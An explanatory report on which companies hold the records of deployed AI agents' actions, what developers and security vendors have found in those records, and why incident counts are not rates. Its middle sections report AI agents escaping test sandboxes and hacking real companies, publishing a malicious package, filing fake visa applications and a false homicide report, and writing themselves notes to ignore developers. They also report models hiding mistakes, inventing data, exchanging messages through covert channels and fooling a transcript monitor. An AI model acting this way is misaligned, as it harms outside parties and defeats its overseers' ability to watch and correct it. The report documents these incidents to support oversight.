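# Who holds the data on how deployed AI agents behave, and what that means for oversight

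## What records does an AI agent leave, and who keeps them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command shell or the interface of another program. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent renewing a company's insurance looks up the old policy, writes to brokers, compares the replies and fills in the forms, often with nobody watching each step. Definitions differ on how much independence a system needs to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, requires, among other things, write access to a computer, a choice of tools and at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

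A tool call is one action that an agent takes through a tool, such as running a command or submitting a form. A transcript is the full record of one run: the instructions, the agent's written reasoning if it was kept, and the tool calls and their results. Telemetry is data that a system automatically sends about its own operation, ranging from a count of calls to a complete transcript. The developer is the company that trains the model the agent runs on. The deployer is the organization that uses the agent in its own business or product. A data holder is any party that has records of what agents did and can decide who else sees them. The developer, the deployer and several other companies involved in running the agent can all be data holders.

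### Deployed, internal and test evidence

A deployed agent does real work for users or customers. An agent in training is learning from the tasks it attempts, and an agent in testing does tasks that researchers set. Developers also use their own agents in-house, often before public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define this internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it.

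Findings from one setting don't transfer easily to another. In a test, researchers choose the scenarios (often to provoke misbehavior), keep every transcript and know how many runs they made. They can therefore calculate how often a behavior occurs, but only for those scenarios. In internal use, the work is real and the safeguards may be weaker. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and permissions that no outside customer gets, such as launching training runs. Most people want to know about deployment, where the records are scattered across many companies.

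A single incident can involve both a test environment and real-world systems. In 2026 an agent in an OpenAI evaluation broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence was then split between the test log and Hugging Face's own logs.

### One task, seven sets of records

In a hypothetical case, an electricity supplier buys an agent from a software company to handle its mail. A customer writes that she has moved. The agent reads her email, looks up her record in the supplier's database and files a change-of-address form on the local grid operator's website.

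The model only takes in and produces text. The agent product sends it the supplier's instructions, a list of tools and the email, and the model replies with a request to look up the customer. The product does the lookup, adds the result to the history and sends the history back. The model then replies with a request to fill in the form. So a company that the model calls pass through gets the text, while a company that the actions pass through gets their effects.

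| Layer | What it can record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text of each model call, with its time, session and paying account | Whether the tools really did what the text reports; anything the product removed before the call; what happened at the grid operator |
| Agent product | The whole transcript, and the same for its other clients | The inside of the model; what the grid operator did with the form |
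| Cloud host | Prompts and replies, if it serves the model and the settings allow; otherwise computing use, traffic and billing | Why the agent did what it did, unless it has the text |
| Tool provider (the customer database) | The query, the account behind it and the record returned | The email, the reasoning and the form |
| Deployer (the supplier) | The email, its own database logs and whatever log the product passes on | The inside of the model; how the agent behaves for other clients |
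| Security product | Whatever its sensors or the deployer's feeds deliver: processes, files, connections, sometimes prompts | Everything outside those feeds |
| Website reached | The form, the login, the network address and the time | The email, the instructions, the model, and perhaps the fact that an agent was involved |

The agent product has the fullest record of the run, but that record ends at the grid operator's web page. The hardest records to connect are those at the two ends of the chain, held by the model vendor and the victim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for agents that call a model over the internet. In its account, the vendor logs inputs, outputs, sessions and accounts for a limited time but doesn't see the agent's tools or outside actions. The victim sees the actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, but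 none of these identifies the vendor, the session or the paying account. In the Hugging Face case, the victim was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

The electricity example is an easier case because the agent logs in as the supplier, so the grid operator at least knows whom to contact. An agent that overloads a stranger's server or runs a phone scam doesn't reveal whom to contact.

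### OpenTelemetry, and why the contents are often missing

Many of these companies need to pass records to one another, and a common format helps. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It predates the current agents and has been extended to cover them. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a company that sells a product built on the standard, gives the usual account of its parts. Logs record events, metrics are measurements such as response time or cost, and a trace links the steps of one job in order, with each step called a span. The address change would produce one span for the agent's whole run, one for each call to the model and one for each use of a tool.

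OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide fields in a span for an agent's name, identifier and version. For a single model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the type of operation and the provider, and recommend token counts (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). The name of a tool is also a recommended field. The instructions, the chat history, the model's replies, and the arguments and results of a tool call are all "opt-in", meaning software should leave them out unless somebody switches them on.

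The standard's reasons are that prompts and outputs are large and likely to contain personal data. Storing them costs money and may fall under privacy rules, and a company may want its engineers to see performance data without reading customers' messages. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, the standard suggests keeping the contents in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to them in the telemetry.

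These are good reasons, but under the default, the telemetry in the example shows only that the supplier's mail agent ran, called a certain model a certain number of times, used two tools in order and hit no errors. It would look the same if the agent had pulled up another customer with the same surname and moved her instead.

By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. It advises deployers to protect those logs against tampering. Where several agents work together across organizations, it makes whoever runs the coordinating layer responsible for keeping the trail coherent. In the electricity case, nobody runs such a layer across both the supplier and the grid operator.

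The format is also unsettled. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a software vendor's blog post (Wang, 2026), reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on August 21 the repository still had no official release and was still labeled "Development". Under the standard, existing recording tools should also keep emitting the older version of the fields unless a user opts in to the new one, so two companies can both follow OpenTelemetry and still hold records that don't match.

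### The holders in turn

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained the models (GPT, Claude and Gemini) behind nearly all the leading agent products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued. But these developers don't necessarily have the transcripts. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, reports that some enterprise customers can turn off the logging of inputs and outputs altogether. Other customers reach the model through a cloud host, and then the records also depend on the host's settings.

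On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a setting can determine who keeps the data. AWS's Bedrock service runs models from several developers. An AWS help page, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, says it does not. AWS's newer documentation, *Data retention*, describes a choice of modes. In one, AWS writes no prompts or replies to durable storage. In another, it may keep the data and share it with the model's developer, and certain models are available only in that mode. If a customer doesn't choose a mode, each model uses its default. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* called this a broken deal, because regulated and European companies had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from model developers. But the change helps oversight in one way, because a developer that receives the data can look for misuse in it.

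Bedrock customers can also keep their own copy. If they turn on invocation logging, the service sends every prompt and reply to a storage location named in the logging configuration. According to Trend Micro's *Validate Model Invocation Log Destination Ownership*, that location should belong to the same account that runs the agent.

The company that sells an agent product can hold more data on the agent's behavior than any of its clients. Bollinger and colleagues write that when a vendor builds an agent into a commercial service, the client gets a filtered report of its own activity, while the vendor keeps the detailed telemetry and is the only party able to compare clients. Suppose the mail agent makes the same mistake at fifty electricity suppliers. Each supplier would have one odd case on file, and only the vendor could see that the mistake was widespread. According to Bollinger and colleagues,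 the vendor has no obligation to disclose this.

Tool providers hold only a small part of the record by design. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools, specifies that the server behind a tool should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, the application in which the agent runs. This is sound security practice, but it means that a database company can see thousands of strange queries without knowing what anyone asked the agents to do.

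Deployers hold the business records, such as emails, customer records and complaints that arrive a week later. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) considers a regulated firm that rents its model. The firm may be able to log inputs, outputs and tool calls at its own gateway, if the contract allows. It has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or internal traces, and the vendor may update the model while the firm is using it.

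Even the gateway, the proxy through which agents' requests to models are supposed to pass, can miss nearly all of them. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed four coding agents in real use by one small group for 93 days. The transcripts on the programmers' own machines showed 6,775 requests, but the gateway had only 91 of them. The other 98.7% ran under personal-style subscription logins that bypass it. In a separate trace of 60 requests, the gateway had routed the requests to one company's model while the agent's transcript named another's. The researchers offer these results from a single group as proof that the blind spot exists, not as an estimate of its size. Still, an employer that counts its agents' activity at the gateway may be counting very little of it.

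Security vendors and monitoring companies get records only if whoever runs the agent lets them. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, documents how to send it the OpenTelemetry records that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can produce. Other products run on the agent's machine, where sensors in the core of the operating system can record the files the agent opens and the processes it starts. The agent cannot easily erase these records, even if it rewrites its own log, but they do not show what the user asked for.

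### When nobody central holds anything

All of this applies when the model runs on somebody else's computers. But developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. If the electricity supplier ran such a model on its own servers, the table would lose its rows for the model developer and the cloud host. The supplier could keep a better record than before or none at all, and no outside company would know which.

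When a private person runs the agent at home, no institution is left to hold its records. Bollinger and colleagues describe this set-up as having no billing relationship and no third party that can see the agent. The transcript, if there is one, stays on a disk until its owner deletes it. An engineer told them that such an agent looks to the websites it visits like a human using the same browser and connection. Whoever has the machine can still find traces of the agent in the operating system.

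The use of an open-weight model is hidden from outsiders only when someone runs the model privately. Many people use these models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, and as Chocron and colleagues point out, those calls go through an account like any others.

Nobody knows how much agent activity goes unseen. One count that Bollinger and colleagues cite found 43.1 million downloads of 8,608 open-weight models that people had modified to remove safety behavior. The count doesn't show how often those models were run or separate agents from chatbots. Their interviewees doubted that models on consumer hardware could reason well enough to matter much for now, but that judgment dates from the first half of 2026, and such judgments go out of date quickly. Proposals for oversight mostly don't extend to locally run models either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty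 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology already in production, but the ratings draw on evidence from commercial providers and treat local use as a limit on the mechanisms' coverage.

### How much sits with whom

No public source gives the number of agent transcripts in existence, the share that each kind of company holds, or how many deployers have turned on content recording. The engineering papers that Bollinger and colleagues relied on describe the traces that agents could leave, but not what proportion survives or for how long.

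The table above shows roughly who has technical access to the data. A company may keep less than it has access to, because it may have promised not to record prompts, set its systems to discard them, or delete them after a short retention period.

Legally, contracts and account settings usually put the customer in charge of the records. The European Union's AI Act also sets a minimum retention period for systems it classes as high-risk, once those rules apply. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Both articles cover only logs under the organization's own control, so a deployer whose vendor keeps everything has little to retain. Each organization also has to judge whether its own use is high-risk, and the electricity supplier might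 well conclude that changing addresses is not.

The third thing to check is whether the records are published, which has little to do with the other two. A duty to keep logs does not require the holder to show them to anyone. The records made public so far are mostly those that holders chose to release and transcripts that users posted themselves.

### Why the people who need the evidence have so little of it

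Companies keep these records to send bills, fix faults, catch abuse and defend themselves in disputes, and none were created for oversight. Each company keeps the part that serves its own purpose. The model calls don't pass through the systems of the people who would use the records for something else.

An outsider affected by an agent experiences its actions directly but has the least information about it. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-checking agent that overloads another company's server. That company has a full log of the requests but cannot link them to the account behind them. It may not know that it is dealing with an agent, because most products in the Index do not disclose to third parties by default that they are AI. Partly for this reason, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers when they interact with others.

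Researchers have no standing in the chain because they are neither customers nor suppliers. Companies have the strongest reasons to withhold the material researchers would most like to read: source code, passwords and customers' letters. One specialist whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought voluntary sharing of safety data "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic route.

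Regulators could in principle demand records, but they need to know what to ask for and from whom. Once a product is on the market, they can learn about it from user complaints, press coverage and competitors' tests. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such evidence, so a regulator cannot independently find out which systems a developer runs in-house or what those systems do. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

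This lack of access could be remedied. In *Safe beyond sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) found that governments had not yet gained the power to obtain this kind of information about AI, and that hosts held it back because of concerns about competition and privacy. They contrasted this with banking. Credit card companies also have competitors and customers whose privacy they must protect, yet they continuously send anonymized payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which publishes it for anyone to study.

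## What have AI companies found in their own logs?

Most of what the public knows about agents in real use comes from companies that have studied their own records. Some of these studies describe what people ask deployed agents to do, how long the agents run and who approves their actions. Others report misconduct, and companies published many of these reports soon after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The misconduct reports draw mainly on tests, training and internal use, so although there are now good figures on how deployed agents normally work, there is very little on how often they go wrong.

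### How long agents run, and who is watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of deployment records. The first comes from Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second comes from the company's public API, through which customers' software calls Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into one agent's run. The researchers therefore analyzed single tool calls, each with its accompanying instructions and conversation, and could not reconstruct how an agent's actions combined over a run. For both sets they used Clio, a tool that has Claude read the records and shows staff only grouped results.

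Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause and that users were also trusting the agent with bigger jobs. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. It measures extreme cases in a changing population, and a faster model would shorten a turn without doing less work.

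By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks users move from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks that need more correction, a possibility mentioned in one of the paper's footnotes. The data can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

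Claude rated the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls from the API on scales of 1 to 10. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. All the figures for human involvement are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none.

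Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests. The riskiest group of actions involved hiding code that steals access keys, and the company suspects that many such cases were security tests. When Claude ordered a financial trade, the researchers had no way to know whether anybody executed it. To protect privacy, the analysis also dropped any group of actions with too few calls or too few customers. This matters little for describing normal use, but it makes the method badly suited to finding serious misconduct, which is likely to be rare and unusual.

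### What the agents are doing

Anthropic's second large study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical prompt set off about ten actions, and some set off more than a hundred.

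The work changed quickly. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. The growth in operating software probably matters most for oversight, because a mistake on a running system can affect people other than the programmer.

The study's main subject was user expertise. Claude rated how well each user understood the task. Sessions rated novice had about five actions per prompt, compared with twelve for those rated expert. The strictest measure of success required both a favorable judgment from the classifier and hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met it 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The researchers checked some of the labels against automatic telemetry, which showed code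 changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labeled as writing or changing code. They could not see whether anyone later used the code.

The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation, although it describes this use as a substantial share of activity. These are the runs in which a person was least likely to notice a problem.

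Companies that pass users' requests to several developers' models can compare those models in a way that Anthropic cannot. In December 2025, one such company, OpenRouter, published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The study found that programming had become one of the largest uses. But tokens measure the volume of text, which is a poor guide to how much harm an agent does. An agent that keeps rereading the same files uses far more tokens than one that deletes a database with a single command.

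Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine and a browser with a built-in agent, has also published a usage study (Yang et al., 2025). According to Anthropic's summary, the study found that productivity and learning tasks dominate. On Anthropic's API, by contrast, software engineering accounted for nearly half of tool calls. Each company's logs reflect its own customers, and nobody has combined them.

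### Anthropic's search through old tests

The searches for misconduct began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Anthropic started reviewing old transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs.

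All three took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

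The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that was to investigate the incidents. These runs included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. According to its September 9 assessment, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as bad or worse.

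A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other, milder behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, gotten around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

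During tests, Claude filed 20 applications for US visas on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). It also sent the Philadelphia authorities a made-up report of a homicide. The government had not processed any of the applications when Anthropic discovered them. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of the cases in its October report as minimal, but Claude filed the August applications after the company had begun reviewing old cybersecurity tests.

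### OpenAI's growing count

The number of known incidents at OpenAI kept rising. In late July, CTech relayed a Reuters report that an internal review had found more cases of agents breaching containment during tests. One source said the breaches were limited in scope and that none of the agents was believed to have left OpenAI's network. By September 26, the company had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

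*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a batch of incidents that the company released on September 16. An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself into its summaries of earlier work, including one to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Models in training hid mistakes and invented missing data. One model searched public code for leaked access keys and then made up the earnings figures it needed when it couldn't get them. Others used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training tasks that OpenAI meant to keep separate. In two further cases, models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking, and a group of agents did the same with a workbook, despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest incident dated from the previous October.

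One source counted six new incidents at OpenAI in mid-September, while Reuters counted roughly two dozen in all. Ten days later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. These figures may be compatible, because Mills's sources included failed attempts to get around safeguards as well as successful ones, and some of the episodes came from tests that deliberately provoke misbehavior. Most of the cases had caused no known harm.

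Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Did any of this involve deployed agents?

Hardly any of these reports concern agents working for customers. Anthropic's four break-ins happened in pre-release tests, with models that lacked the public versions' safeguards, and its October cases come from tests and internal use. Meta's and Google's cases also came from tests. At least two of OpenAI's six September incidents happened during training. Fried and Sabin write that the models behind the two uploads did not ask "the user", but they don't say whether that user was a customer.

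Mills reports that some of the tens of thousands of episodes occurred "in the real world", but doesn't say how many. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning work for customers. The agent that filed visa applications also acted in the real world, on a real government website, but it did so during a test, without a request from any customer.

Developers have a practical reason to search their test logs first, since they can read them freely. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the customer records behind the February study because of privacy rules. Anthropic believes misconduct like that in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have more safeguards.

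The company tested part of this claim by replaying three of the incidents through the filters on its public models, which would have blocked all three. It also tried the filter that checks Claude Code's actions in "auto mode", an optional setting that lets Claude work without asking for approval each time. That filter would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 runs, but only 7% in the internal model's run, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. These are useful tests of the safeguards, but they don't show how often customers' agents need them.

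### Why a count is not a rate

A rate is a count divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Anthropic's rate depends heavily on which activity is counted as exposure. The first search covered 141,006 runs, six of them bad, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, the total was seven bad runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work. Neither figure is a rate for customers.

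The totals also depend on what is counted. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, one of which affected 15 outside systems. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the number of organizations notified, some of which may have had trouble with the same group of agents.

Even a small rate can also produce an alarming count if a company does enough runs. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, though Anthropic had designed the task so that the model could solve it only by escaping. If a company did a million runs like that, its logs would contain 15,000 attempted escapes. Mills's sources said that developers do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

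To get from the incidents a company finds to the number that probably occurred, one needs three more figures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out, on inspection, to be real. The other two are the share of all activity that the company searched and the share of real incidents that its search catches. Then:

estimated incidents = cases flagged × precision ÷ (share of activity searched × share of incidents caught)

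The table applies this to an invented company whose agents make 10 million runs a year. None of the figures comes from a real developer.

| Invented case | Cases flagged | Precision | Activity searched | Incidents caught | Real incidents found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial search | 500 | 40% | 20% | 50% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Same result, weaker search | 500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 200 | 10,000 |
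| Full search | 2,500 | 40% | 100% | 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The company would announce 200 incidents in each of the first two rows, although the true number is five times as high in the second. In the third row it would announce 1,000 and look five times worse than in the first, only because it searched more; its agents behaved no differently. If agents cause 2,000 incidents in 10 million runs one year and 3,000 in 20 million runs the next, the count rises by half, but the rate falls from one in 5,000 runs to about one in 6,700.

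The formula assumes that unsearched activity resembles the activity that was searched. Companies usually search first where they expect trouble, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity tests, so scaling up from those results would overestimate the total. Estimating each kind of activity separately would correct for this, but it requires searching at least a sample of each.

The share of incidents caught is the hardest figure to get because it depends on how many incidents nobody found. Anthropic's wider search recovered all four known cases, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still recover all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic's search may also find known cases more easily than unknown ones, because the people who built it knew what the known cases looked like.

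Anthropic reports that one of its regular monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only around 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and would probably have missed the incident. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also a Claude model, accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The share of incidents caught can therefore depend heavily on which parts of a transcript the monitor reads, and readers can't correct for this if a company publishes only its count of incidents.

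### Can developers be trusted to report on themselves?

A developer that studies its own agents chooses what to ask, which classifier to use and when to publish. These choices matter even if the developer is honest, because readers don't have the records and can't rerun the analysis.

Anthropic's February study ends by warning policymakers that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The finding about experienced users partly supports this. But Anthropic would be subject to such a rule, and it based the advice on data that only it can examine. The classifiers raise a similar problem, since Anthropic used Claude to judge how risky Claude's actions were and whether its work had succeeded. Anthropic published the prompt it used to classify human involvement, so outsiders can criticize the wording, but they can't try a different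 prompt on the same transcripts.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI knew for weeks that its agents were using a German coding wiki as a message board, but confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. The agents had been active on the site since mid-May and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI's explanation, in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar incidents might be a reasonable way to avoid repetition, but outsiders need to know about them to see that a problem is recurring. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened.

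By then OpenAI had already set itself deadlines. Under the process it announced on September 16, it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation, Fried and Sabin report. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. OpenAI decides which track each case belongs on, and the cases outsiders have most reason to ask about will tend to go on the slow one because they affected somebody else. Employees can take a disagreement to senior leadership. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard.

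Anthropic published much faster, within a week of finding its first three incidents, and its early interpretation was less reliable as a result. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's conduct. It was also somewhat optimistic because its newest model had stopped on its own. In September it withdrew the first judgment. Claude's reasoning had been biased toward believing it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The reason for optimism also weakened, because when researchers had the newest model continue many times from the point where it had stopped, it backed off in only about 5.5% of attempts.

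The company publicly corrected the July reading, even though that reading had favored it. The September assessment contains other admissions that a firm concerned only with its image would have left out. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made one version with extra exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so the company released that one. It now calls that decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

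A conflict of interest can also give a developer reason to emphasize alarming incidents. Anthropic uses the same assessment to argue for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and such incidents support that argument. Readers therefore can't assume that a developer's figures are too low.

Only the developers could have done most of this work, which is the strongest point in their favor. PyPI's automatic systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, but they could not have identified it as part of a test of an AI model. The organizations Anthropic first reached didn't know anyone had broken in. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), was encouraged that Anthropic had reviewed its records and disclosed the results quickly, but concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

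Anthropic has also published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run so that others can check the company's interpretation. The transcripts of the other six runs remain private, as do the hundreds of millions of transcripts in which the company reports finding nothing as serious.

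## What do security companies see, and how far can their figures be trusted?

Companies that sell computer security run software on the machines where people use agents. Their records therefore come mainly from deployed agents and cover several developers' products. The companies have published figures from these records and from surveys, but the figures are mostly counts of alarms and suspicions. Readers who treat them as counts of misconduct will conclude that deployed agents go wrong far more often than the evidence shows.

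### Where the records come from

Much of the published data comes from endpoint software, which employers install on laptops and servers to catch attackers. It records which program started which other program, and with what command. According to *CrowdStrike report* (Shilovsky, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike can use these records to distinguish alarms set off by agents from those set off by people, because many firms run coding assistants directly on employees' machines.

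Because these records lack the user's request, it can be hard to tell why an agent acted as it did. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Sophos of its customers' Windows machines, describes a case in which the coding agent Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, which attackers use to keep access to a computer. The script's name suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm its purpose. An agent that runs on somebody else's servers may not appear in these records at all.

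Network and identity tools show even less of what an agent is doing. *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents*, by Kovrr, a company that sells AI governance software, compares an agent summarizing a help file with one reading a file of passwords. A network monitor shows the same encrypted connection to the model's developer in both cases. An identity system shows only that somebody issued the agent a login token, and if several agents share an account, it can't show which of them acted. Kovrr reached these conclusions by reasoning, not measurement, and concedes that good endpoint software narrows the gap.

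Gateways between agents and their models or tools can record whole prompts and tool calls, but only for traffic that goes through them. In the small group that Hou and colleagues followed, almost no traffic went through a gateway.

Vendors also investigate break-ins for clients. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) mentions thousands of such investigations a year and telemetry from more than 625,000 customers. An investigator can combine logs from every system the client controls, which gives the fullest picture of a single event. But an investigation starts only when somebody notices a problem and asks for help, and the first organizations that Anthropic told about its models' break-ins had not noticed them.

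### Five figures from 2026

Some vendor figures come from telemetry, some from surveys and some from demonstrations the vendor set up itself. The most widely repeated figure on agents appears in CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers the industry survey *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, and Claw Times (2026) covers a survey by HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems.

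| Source | Evidence and sample | What it counts | Headline figure | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Telemetry from customers, July 2025 to June 2026 | "Detection leads": activity that may deserve a closer look | Agents trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate of people | No; the data is proprietary |
| Sophos | Telemetry from customers' Windows machines, seven days in June 2026 | Machines on which an agent's activity triggered a security rule | 56.2% of blocking hits involved access to credentials | Partly; Sophos prints example commands but no machine counts |
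| *State of AI Agent Security 2026* | Survey of organizations that use agents | "Confirmed or suspected" security incidents in the past year | 88% of organizations had one | No; respondents report on themselves |
| HiddenLayer | Survey of 250 IT and security leaders | AI breaches that respondents reported | Agents account for more than one in eight | No; respondents report on themselves |
| Kovrr | Demonstration with five coding agents, six sessions, one task | How well the agents' telemetry follows the OpenTelemetry standard; no incidents | 5% to 100% of fields used the standard names | Largely; others can run the same products |

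### What CrowdStrike's 2.5 refers to

A lead is only weak evidence of an incident. CrowdStrike's threat hunters analyze 7 trillion events a day, which yield more than 14 million leads a day. They send customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. This isn't a false-alarm rate, because many leads may belong to the same attack, but the great majority of leads evidently never reach a customer as a warning. For oversight, the useful figure would be the share of agent-triggered leads that turned out to be real incidents, which CrowdStrike doesn't give alongside the 2.5.

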